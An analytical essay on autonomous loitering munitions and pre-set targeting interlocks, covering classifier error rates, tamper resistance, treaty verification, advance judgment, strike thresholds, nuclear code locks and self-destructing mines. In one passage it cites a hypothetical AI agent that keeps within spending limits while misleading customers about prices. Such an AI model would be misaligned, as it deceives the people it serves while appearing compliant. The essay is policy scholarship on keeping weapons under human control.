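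Different image-recognition models also make some of the same errors, though how many depends on the task. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted images into groups by content and found that four object detectors shared, on average, 86% of the groups they handled worst. Three models that classify whole images shared only 31%. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that errors coincide most when models have similar algorithms, training data or a common base model. Buying the two best models may not prevent shared errors. Among language models, at least, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate ones were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

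Running the same model twice is a particularly poor second check. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), vision-language models that marked objects in an image repeated 64% to 83% of their errors on a second attempt, and a different model was better at flagging errors. In the invented example, a second check that repeated 64% of the first check's wrong passes would let through at least 12.7 objects that are not lawful targets. At most 43% of the objects that passed would then be lawful targets, compared with 96% if the checks were independent.

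In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) combined several detectors in a driving simulator and compared voting rules. They point out that no voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes.

The same limit applies to AULA's option of requiring verdicts from several officers' interlocks. If they all take the label from one classifier, the extra verdicts don't correct a wrong label. Catching one would require evidence from different sources, such as a radar and a heat sensor with software trained on different data, though a good decoy might still fool both.

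Different sensors also don't help when the rule is wrong. If the rule allows strikes on armoured vehicles, a camera, a radar and a heat sensor could all correctly identify an armoured ambulance as an armoured vehicle and allow the strike. Similarly, in the missile experiment, separate programmers made the same mistake because they worked from the same ambiguous specifications.

### Target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

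The 2% error rate is invented, and published tests often find much higher rates when conditions change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on radar images from two simple scenes to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle. It correctly identified 96.8% of new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from three cluttered scenes it had not trained on.

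The network had partly learned the background. With the vehicles blanked out of every image, a network could still identify the correct type 63% of the time when the training and test images came from the same scenes, compared with 2.5% for guessing. On an older collection of images of ten military vehicles, the figure was 73%, compared with 10% for guessing. In new scenes the background was misleading, and removing it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. A munition with this weakness might classify a vehicle partly by its surroundings.

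Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the nearest one in the training data, averaging 57% at a 15-degree gap, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. In another test, Shaya left some vehicles out of the training images at one angle but included the rest. With a 45-degree gap, the network labelled 89.5% of the images of the missing vehicles as a vehicle it had trained on at that angle. Such a network could easily identify an unfamiliar ambulance as a known troop carrier. This one had no "unknown" option, however, so a better design might do less harm.

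Shaya suggests that the software could compare the current angle with the nearest one in its library for each possible vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This check would suit an interlock because an angle, unlike the type of vehicle, is a measured number, so a small chip could make the comparison. If the link to the analyst were down, the munition would hold fire.

Recognition from camera images can be just as uneven. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose vision model, without extra training, on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model was 81% accurate on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The researchers link the variation to video quality.

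Finding vehicles can be as hard as identifying them. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available detectors on new military footage. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, a category that included both tanks and cars. The best average precision, a score that falls with both missed objects and false detections, was just under 30%. On a stricter version of the score that requires more accurate outlines, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air. Some of the low scores reflect errors that hardly matter in battle, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel out of its outline. The researchers still conclude that training on military images is crucial.

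None of these tests used the classifiers in fielded weapons, which may have been trained on better military data. Separating tanks from cars is also easier than naming 40 types of civilian vehicle, and a weapon trained on the right vehicles in the right terrain should do considerably better. Still, the tests give good reason to doubt that results from one test range will hold in a new area. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and they warn that such failures are difficult to detect. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to collect data that capture every aspect of a battlefield.

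A moderate decline in the classifier's accuracy would greatly reduce the share of passed objects that are lawful targets, and the interlock would show no sign of a fault. In the invented example, if new terrain raised the rate of wrong passes from 2% to 10%, that share would fall from 32% to about 9%, even if the classifier still found 95% of the lawful targets.

### Tampering and capture

An interlock also has to withstand deliberate attack. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition can study its chip for months. Designers can make the chip hard to open, have it erase its secrets if someone tries, and give each munition different keys so that one captured weapon does not compromise the rest. Even so, a well-equipped state may eventually defeat any chip.

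Ansari, who writes about governing the chips that train AI models, argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it, rather than tamper-proof hardware. This is a sensible standard for equipment that inspectors visit regularly, but it is not enough for a munition in flight, because a broken seal doesn't prevent a strike unless the chip detects the interference and blocks firing.

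An interlock is harder to protect from the military that owns the weapon than from an enemy, because the owner has the weapon, its designs and the signing keys, and can remove the interlock or load new rules whenever it likes. The owner can test the interlock itself, but other countries would have to trust the result it reports unless someone from outside could check.

### Who can verify the interlock

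Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this for a treaty banning most autonomous weapons. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts. Remotely controlled weapons would remain legal under the treaty, and turning one into an autonomous weapon could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They would instead let inspectors check afterwards that a person had ordered a particular strike:

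1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records identity codes from physical keys that the operator and commander carry.
2. The state keeps the record. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores the time and a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
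4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. The codes reveal nothing about tactics.
5. If a strike looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, checks it against the hash and confirms that the command came before the shot.

This would make it hard to alter the record after a strike, but it would not prove that the record was accurate when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person. A state could also refuse to hand over the record, though that would look suspicious.

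The scheme does not fit the jammed munition, because nobody orders the individual strike, the second box cannot receive the hash, and the explosion destroys the box. It could be adapted by storing a hash of the plan, the target profile and the classifier's version in a box at the launch site. After a strike beside the unlisted clinic, inspectors could then confirm which list of sites the staff had loaded and when an officer approved it. Gubrud and Altmann would probably not accept this as human control, because they want commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment.

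Research on AI chips gives some idea of how ready the hardware is. Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms for governing these chips, ranging from those governments could use now, such as cloud companies' billing records, to speculative ones. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and hardware that enforces limits, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but these counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they offer weak protection against cheating.

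A weapon's interlock would be simpler to build than these meters, because it only has to compare a few numbers, while a meter has to track an enormous computation. But the interlock would probably be harder to inspect. Large data centres use a lot of power and are difficult to hide, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. A small drone may need only an ordinary chip, and a state could store thousands of undeclared drones.

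A military could let inspectors examine a small, open interlock without revealing much. It would be far more reluctant to show them the classifier and the target profile, because an enemy who learned the details could use them to disguise its tanks. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that the munition never strikes anything the classifier scores below 0.9, but not to find out how often the classifier is wrong when it gives a score of 0.9.

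## Whether a rule written in advance still carries the commander's judgment

Suppose the interlock works perfectly, and a loitering munition strikes a tank 90 minutes after launch because a pre-set rule allows it. Supporters of such rules say the strike expresses a judgment the commander made in advance. Critics say that nobody judged this particular strike and that the rule makes that hard to see.

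### The case for advance judgment

Blycha and colleagues, who designed AULA, describe its rules as "judgment written in advance". An officer decides how the weapon should treat certain kinds of case, and the interlock applies that decision to each proposed act. In their view, the officer's judgment is therefore applied to the act at the moment it occurs. They compare the officer to someone who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and to whom any trade made within those settings can fairly be attributed. They add that the law has long let one person direct a large workforce by delegating authority within defined limits.

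Devitt reaches a similar position by separating command from control. Under "meaningful human command", a commander can be responsible for a weapon without constantly directing it, provided the commander is free to decide, knows enough to foresee the consequences, and is capable of making the decision. These conditions may be easier to meet before a battle than during one, because training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not careful deliberation. A commander who spends a morning with a lawyer, an engineer and a map may think much harder about a strike than an operator who has four seconds to approve it on a screen.

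This is a good argument against assuming that later judgment is always better. The commander has more time before launch but less information. Devitt adds that people can feel responsible for things they set in motion long ago, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting.

Military orders are another precedent. A general who tells a regiment to hold fire until the enemy crosses a river has decided when the regiment will shoot, even if the general is asleep when it does. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters for the machine and make sure it has the information to apply them.

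### What the share-price comparison shows

An investor who orders a broker to sell at £8 has chosen a number that the exchange measures exactly and that is very close to what the investor cares about. A commander's rule to strike anything that scores 0.9 or more as an armoured vehicle relies on a software estimate of what the object is, but the commander cares about whether it is a lawful target worth destroying.

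The investor also bears most of the loss from choosing a bad price, but when a commander chooses a bad target profile, the loss falls on others, such as the people in an armoured ambulance. We let people take risks with their own money that we would not let them take with other people's lives. The investor can cancel the order before the sale or buy the shares back afterwards. The commander cannot cancel the strike once jamming has cut the link, and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

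Orders set in advance can go badly wrong even in markets. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, some automatic orders sold shares for as little as one cent. The investors who placed those orders had failed to imagine that the price could fall so far, so the sales did not reflect a judgment that one cent was a fair price. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The comparison shows that a person can fairly be held responsible for what happens within limits they set. But people can be responsible for an outcome they never judged. A homeowner who rigs a shotgun to fire when the door opens is responsible for killing whoever comes in, whether a burglar or a firefighter, but has made no judgment about that person. Blycha and colleagues give a good reason to hold the officer responsible for a strike, but they do not show that the officer judged it.

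### Orders to people and orders to machines

Military orders are a closer comparison because lives are at stake and the person who gives the order is often absent. But soldiers interpret their orders. If they are told to fire on any vehicle that crosses a bridge and the first one is a school bus, most will hold fire because they understand the order's purpose.

Devitt acknowledges that orders to people leave them room to work out how to get the job done, while orders to a machine have to spell out many more options. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The alternative was to give subordinates an aim and let them choose how to achieve it, but a munition with pre-set rules always follows a detailed plan.

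Frightened or vengeful soldiers can use discretion to do terrible things, so a machine's rigidity is useful for some rules. A ban on striking near a hospital, for example, works better if nobody in the field can reinterpret it. But rigidity is dangerous in a permission to strike armoured vehicles, because whoever uses that permission has to notice when they shouldn't strike.

Patients' advance care directives, the medical model for Devitt's proposal, are also a discouraging precedent. Devitt reports extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. Devitt answers that militaries can limit machines, so it may be possible to plan acceptably for some of the machines' functions. This is plausible for a robot that searches a collapsed mine, one of Devitt's less controversial examples,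 but less so for a munition that searches 100 square kilometres of enemy territory.

### Rules with unclear edges

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules cannot settle every case in advance. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". It arises partly because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, which also leaves their aims partly unsettled. They may not have considered whether quiet in the park matters more than a child's enjoyment until a child arrives with the toy car.

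"Armoured vehicle" has the same problem. The term clearly covers a working enemy tank, but it is less clear whether the commander would want to strike an armoured police van carrying prisoners, a recovery vehicle towing a wreck, or a tank that its crew abandoned a week ago. If Hart is right, the commander may have no view about these cases before they come up, and then the rule has no earlier judgment to carry. The munition will still calculate a score and either strike or hold fire, without any person having decided what it should do in that case.

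Blycha and colleagues accept that a rule can omit something that turns out to be relevant, and that the interlock doesn't constrain whatever the rule omits. In their business example, an AI agent obeys a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners while misleading customers about prices. They also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, the purpose people put into it must be the one they really desire. This is difficult because, as Hart argued, people often work out what they want only when they see the particular case.

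### Weighing harm and calling off an attack

Proportionality is especially hard to settle before launch because both the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage can change. The harm depends on who is near the target. The ICRC points out that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes as the wider battle develops. A tank advancing on a bridge may be an important target at noon and a minor one at two o'clock, after its army has withdrawn.

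A commander can sometimes assess the military advantage of a strike in light of the larger operation it belongs to. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of an operation against an enemy's whole air-defence system. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the commander has to assess the advantage of each one separately.

Attackers must also call off an attack, where feasible, once they learn it would be unlawful. The ICRC concludes that advance instructions "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", and says the same about technical features such as automatic shutdown.

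One reply is that the law requires only what is feasible. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the munition may search for two hours. The ICRC also argues that commanders can't excuse a missed precaution by pointing to the limits of the weapon they chose. If they could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require them to use it.

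Suppose a tank crew inside the area where the munition may strike decides to surrender. They stop, climb onto the hull and raise their hands. The law now protects the crew, although the tank is still military equipment. An officer watching through a camera would probably hold fire, but the munition gives the tank a score of 0.95 and strikes, killing people whom the commander would have ordered it to spare.

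To protect soldiers who are surrendering, an engineer could forbid strikes on vehicles with people standing on them, but the rule would also protect soldiers riding into battle on tanks. Surrender is also hard to recognise because there is no single agreed signal. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. Sensor data may also look much the same whether a soldier is putting down a rifle or preparing to fire it.

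Better software might eventually recognise a surrender from the munition's camera footage. But no camera can detect a ceasefire that begins 40 minutes after launch, because a tank looks the same before and after the announcement. The ceasefire may still change the tank's legal status. The ICRC notes that an object is a military objective only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and destroying a parked tank during a ceasefire may offer none.

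By then the commander has decided that the strike must not happen, but jamming blocks the recall. The strike then follows from a judgment the commander has withdrawn. It would be strange to say that it carries the commander's judgment at the moment it occurs.

### Whether a machine may select the target

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can complete the legal assessment before launch. The ICRC wants people to complete all of it beforehand. Sari quotes a 2026 edition of the ICRC's paper as saying that determinations of lawfulness "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

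Sari argues that people cannot finish verifying a target before launch, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object the weapon will hit, and at launch nobody knows which object that will be. Even if mobile rocket launchers are always military objectives, someone or something still has to establish that a particular object is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

Verification, on Sari's account, involves four tasks:

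- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier findings describe

When the weapon selects the target, its operator can complete only the legal classification beforehand, and only for a category of objects, which leaves much of the remaining work to the machine. How much this matters depends on the weapon. Sari's easier case is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that looks for the emissions of air-defence radars. Those emissions define the category of target, and the Harpy breaks off its attack if they stop. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on another Israeli munition, the SPICE-250. This weapon would compare camera images with features it has learned to associate with certain vehicles, so its reliability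 would depend on how closely those features match the legal category.

If only people may make legal determinations, and one of those determinations has to wait until after launch, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept this conclusion, according to Sari, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore drop the blanket ban on delegation. The law places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but doesn't prevent them from using a machine to carry it out. The machine has to meet the standard the law sets for people. If people could feasibly verify the target with greater confidence, they must do so, other things being equal.

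The ICRC's approach can work in simple settings. If a commander has established that everything in a stretch of sea that could match the profile is an enemy warship, that finding covers whichever ship the weapon hits. The same reasoning fails for the munition, whose box may contain armoured ambulances. Sari has the better argument here, because a commander who has only made a judgment about armoured vehicles in general has not verified a particular vehicle that nobody has seen.

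But this does not make the munition lawful. Sari also reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the contextual judgments it requires. Sari's account also weakens the claim that the rule carries the commander's judgment to the target, because if verification is not complete until the machine identifies the vehicle, the commander has judged only part of the question.

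### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests of control, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Neither requires a person to be operating the system when it acts. A system passes the tracking test if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. It passes the tracing test if somebody involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

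Applied to the munition, the tests give different answers in different cases:

| What the munition strikes | Does it track the relevant reasons? | Can anyone trace the strike to a person who understands it? |
|---|---|---|
| A working enemy tank in open ground | Yes | Yes, if the approving officer understands the target profile |
| A tank whose crew is surrendering | No, because it cannot detect the reason to spare them | Yes, if the officer knew that it could not recognise surrender |
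| A tank during the ceasefire | No, because the news cannot reach it | Yes, if the officer knowingly accepted a two-hour limit with no means of recall |
| An armoured ambulance | No, because the profile treats it as a target | Doubtful, if the officer did not know what else the profile matched |

A strike can therefore pass the tracing test but fail the tracking test. Better records may identify a responsible officer, but they do not make the munition respond to a surrender.

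The ambulance case shows how tracing can fail even when many competent people take part. The engineer may know that the profile sometimes matches ambulances without knowing where the munition will fly, while the officer may know that ambulances use the road without knowing that they fit the profile, so nobody has all of the necessary understanding.

People can disagree about which reasons are relevant to the tracking test, but the law of armed conflict makes protecting ambulances and people who surrender a relevant reason whatever the commander wants. Without that limit, a defender of the munition could say that the commander wanted to destroy enemy armour quickly and accepted some mistakes. Almost any strike on an armoured vehicle would then pass the test.

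### The value judgment in a threshold

The munition's plan contains several numbers that look technical. One is the score at which it may strike, 0.9, and a little algebra shows that this number also reflects a moral judgment.

Suppose a vehicle is a lawful target with probability p, a correct strike has benefit B, a wrongful strike does harm C, and holding fire has a value of zero. The expected value of striking is p × B − (1 − p) × C, which is positive when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B is 10 and C is 90, for example, the threshold is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9.

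The calculation also works in reverse. If the score is a true probability, a threshold of 0.9 treats one wrongful strike as nine times as bad as one correct strike is good. The implied weight rises very quickly near the top of the scale:

| Threshold for striking | Weight of a wrongful strike relative to a correct one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 looks like a small adjustment, but it more than doubles the weight of a wrongful strike.

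The law does not set a numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which suggests a threshold just above 0.5. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Engineers turning these phrases into thresholds could reasonably pick very different numbers.

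Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on both the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. The formula leads to the same conclusion. If the tank is about to fire on the commander's troops, B might rise from 10 to 30, and the threshold falls to 0.75. If the object might instead be a crowded bus, C might rise to 990, and with B at 10 the threshold becomes 0.99. A single threshold of 0.9 for the whole box would be too strict in the first case and much too loose in the second.

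The formula is a simplification, not a legal test. It leaves out the option of waiting for a better look, which can justify holding fire even above the threshold. It also assumes that the score is the real probability. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck when the "truck" is a set of cardboard wheels. If only half of the vehicles that score 0.9 are lawful targets, striking at that score gives the harm of a wrongful strike no more weight than the benefit of a correct one, while the commander may still believe that the harm is given nine times the weight.

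An engineer might have chosen a confidence threshold of 0.9 as ordinary tuning, because it gave the best balance of missed targets and false alarms on a test range. The legal officer reviews a sentence that permits strikes on "confirmed armoured vehicles", and the commander approves the plan. The engineer has in effect decided how much risk of killing the wrong people is acceptable, although nobody formally delegated a decision about the use of force.

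### Who gets the discretion and who gets the blame

Civilian government went through a similar change decades ago. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described it in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided individual cases themselves, but computers later made most of the decisions with little human involvement. The officials' discretion moved to the people who designed the systems and turned legislation into software.

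The change has advantages, since software applies the same rule to everyone and cannot take a bribe. Students can appeal a wrong grant decision and the agency can pay them later, but people whom a munition strikes by mistake have no such remedy. Voters can also read the rules on student grants, while a military may keep its targeting thresholds secret.

Designers may not be blamed even when discretion has passed to them. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who absorb the blame when a complex system fails to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In such accidents, blame can fall on the nearest operators even if they had limited control over what the automated system did. Devitt applies the idea to soldiers who lose their awareness and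 capacity to act because a decision system has reduced their role, and argues that they are not responsible for the resulting decisions.

AULA could create the same problem, because its record names the officer who approved the plan. An inquiry into a strike on an ambulance would find the officer's name much more easily than the engineer's reason for choosing 0.9. The officer may never have seen that number, or may have had no way to know what it implied.

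Launching a weapon over an inhabited area without asking what its profile might match is still a serious failure in itself, and the commander should answer for it. The people who built the profile and chose the threshold should also answer for their own failures.

### Repairs and what they fix

A military could record who chose each value in the plan, with the reasons and the test results behind it. For the threshold, the record would name the engineer who proposed 0.9 and the officer who accepted it. This would help an inquiry trace the decision and make it harder to blame only the last person who signed. It would protect people near the target only if it led those choosing the values to take more care.

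Commanders could also set the threshold themselves, which would return the value judgment to the person who orders the attack. A plain question would help, such as how many correct strikes would outweigh one wrongful strike. Software could convert the answer into a threshold, as long as testers knew how often vehicles with each score were lawful targets in that terrain. Devitt wants militaries to train commanders in reasoning about probability and assess them on it, and argues that commanders cannot be morally responsible if they receive only partial information. A commander under pressure might still choose a dangerously low threshold, so senior officers would need to set a minimum.

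Making rules expire sooner helps when the facts change. With a 30-minute limit, the munition's authorisation to attack would have ended before the ceasefire began. The commander would also have had to reconsider the target area before launching another munition. For weapons that users cannot deactivate remotely, the ICRC wants a mechanism that makes them destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that shuts them down once they no longer serve their military purpose. A timer can only be set using an estimate of when that will be. And because a crew can surrender in seconds, no practical time limit would reliably protect them.

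Referring unclear cases to a person is the best answer to Hart's problem, because the person can decide what the commander's aim requires once the facts are known. But the software has to recognise that a case is unclear. The surrendering crew's tank scores 0.95, so the munition would strike it without referring it to anyone. A referral also needs a working link and enough sensor data for the person to assess the case properly. Blycha and colleagues warn that people who review too many cases get tired and start approving them by reflex. Their design can respond to too many referrals by narrowing the system's authority or requiring a second approver, but they acknowledge that it cannot control how well a person thinks about each case.

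Sari describes a stricter option, in which the weapon is programmed to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. It would then avoid attacks that require a proportionality assessment, so before launch the commander would have to judge only whether to strike enemy vehicles well away from civilians, which is much more manageable. Sari notes that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all risk to civilian property would be harder than avoiding risk to civilians. The restriction would also not protect the surrendering crew, who are not civilians.

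## Nuclear locks, self-destructing mines and other interlocks already in use

Militaries have relied on interlocks for more than 60 years. Codes prevent people from arming nuclear weapons without permission, and timers destroy landmines after a set period. One treaty bans cluster munitions but exempts weapons with certain technical features, including the ability to detect a single target. The mines and the exempt munitions closely resemble the loitering munition in the earlier example, because nobody can correct them once they have left the aircraft or gun.

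### Codes for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In a history of these locks published by Columbia University, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the United States first developed them because it worried about its allies, not about rogue American officers. Around 1960, inspectors in Germany and Turkey found foreign pilots sitting in planes loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

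President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims:

- stopping a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or war
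- making a captured weapon useless

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops. To deter troops fully, engineers would have to build a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

Locks on nuclear weapons became harder to defeat over time. The earliest took three-digit codes, while the most advanced type Bellovin describes takes 12 digits. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, will disable the weapon until it goes back to the factory. According to a 1987 account quoted by Bellovin, even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but no unauthorised nuclear explosion is known.

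A lock can also stop the people who are supposed to use the weapon. Giles David Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command, describes an "always/never dilemma" in which weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. If only a distant headquarters has the code, a rogue officer cannot use the weapon, but a loyal officer cannot use it either once an enemy destroys the headquarters. A call-home rule creates the same problem for the loitering munition, because an enemy can exploit the rule by jamming the link.

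Wiesner proposed letting any level of command hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, though he acknowledged that this would return control to what it had been before the locks. The Navy did without permissive action links at sea, where capture was unlikely and communication with submarines was difficult. It relied instead on procedures that involved most of a submarine's crew, and later added a separate control system.

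President Eisenhower dealt with the risk of losing contact with commanders by giving some of them advance permission to use nuclear weapons. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment describes such decisions as authorising military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". His decision is a precedent for the advance judgment that supporters of pre-set rules have in mind, but he gave the permission to people, who could still decide not to use the weapons.

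The US military resisted the locks for a long time, according to Bellovin. It eventually accepted them because they let it keep control of its weapons while spreading them out in a crisis, which made the weapons harder to destroy or capture. But when two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the defense secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

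Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for America's Minuteman nuclear missiles, said that until 1977 the code that unlocked them was 00000000. "Everyone knew the combination," he told HuffPost. He believed the Air Force worried more about delaying an authorised launch than about allowing an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (January 2014) reported that the military had told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman.

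Blair (2015) replied with quotations from the launch manuals. In the June 1973 version, the code switches were normally to be set at 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering another number. The crew only had to turn a switch beside the zeros. By March 1978, the checklist included a step for inserting an unlock code.

Blair also quotes a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. In 1977 the command wanted to save money by letting one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To stop the other from launching alone, it decided to remove the code from the launch centre and send it only with a launch order. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other.

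Blair has the better evidence. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if it did not count an unchanging row of zeros as a code, but that would concede his main point. Even with the code set to zeros, a launch also required crew members to turn keys simultaneously and verify other codes, according to HuffPost, which cites the Air Force's museum. Today the crew needs a code to enable the missile and must then cast "launch votes", according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

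Inspectors would need to see an interlock's settings as well as its hardware. An inspector who visited a launch centre in 1973 would have found a lock that was installed and working, but that its owner had set to block nothing. A military could make the munition's interlocks just as ineffective by drawing a box the size of a country or setting the recognition threshold close to zero.

A permissive action link also does not restrict the choice of target. The right code will unlock a warhead whether the target is a missile silo or a city.

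### Two switches that respond to different things

Nuclear weapons also have interlocks against accidents. Bellovin describes sensors that keep a missile's warhead unarmed until they have measured the acceleration, free fall and deceleration of a real flight. A thief who stole only the warhead could not easily reproduce these conditions. Like a clock, the sensors measure something physical, so nobody has to interpret the readings.

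American nuclear weapons use two switches, called strong links, to isolate the firing circuit from stray electricity. One closes only when an operator sends a particular coded signal, and the other only when the weapon follows the right flight path. Engineers estimate that each would wrongly close in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If the failures are independent, both would wrongly close in fewer than one in a million.

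Checks on nuclear weapons are more likely to be independent than interlocks that share one classifier, because a crash or fire is unlikely to imitate both a coded signal and a missile flight. The number of checks also matters. When a B-52 crashed in North Carolina in 1961, the accident defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two bombs.

### Mines with a time limit

An ordinary landmine can kill someone decades after a war. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the same convention under which the current talks on autonomous weapons are held, therefore limits the life of anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop or artillery fires. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that at least 90% of those that become active destroy themselves within 30 days of landing. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it. Together, the two features must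 ensure that no more than one in 1,000 "will function as a mine" 120 days after landing.

If an aircraft drops 1,000 of these mines and they all become active, at most 100 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one may still work as a mine after 120 days. The back-up therefore has to disable all but one of the leftover mines, whether the timers leave 100 or only 20.

The back-up to a mine's self-destruct mechanism is usually a battery that runs down. Once the battery is dead, a mine that needs electricity to explode cannot detonate, so no signal or mechanism has to work to disable it. This is a good model for other interlocks, because the most likely fault, a loss of power, makes the weapon safer.

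The rule still allows all 1,000 mines to be live for most of the first month, and up to 100 to remain live for some time after that. A mine that no longer functions as a mine can still be dangerous because it contains explosive. The percentages do not apply to anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". When states discussed tighter rules for anti-vehicle mines in 2006, how long the mines could stay active was one of the most controversial issues, according to a United Nations summary.

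### How the timers performed in Kuwait

The best public battlefield evidence is in *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon said that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves on time, which would have left about 12. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

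The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable, noting that the contractor had reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, though US forces had fired only 432 of them. This is a serious error, but excluding that type still leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as the department's rate implied. GAO added that the department had offered no alternative figures, and that the department's own programme manager had visited the clearance work and thought it thorough and accurate.

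These figures count different things, but putting them on the same scale gives a sense of the gap:

| Figure | What it counts | Number per 1,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit at 30 days | Active mines that have not self-destructed | 100 |
| Treaty limit at 120 days | Active mines that still work as mines | 1 |
| Pentagon's stated rate | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 0.1 |
| US Army manual, 1998 | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended | 20 to 50 |
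| One sector of Kuwait | Duds found, out of all the mines US forces used in the war | 17, or 10 without the disputed type |

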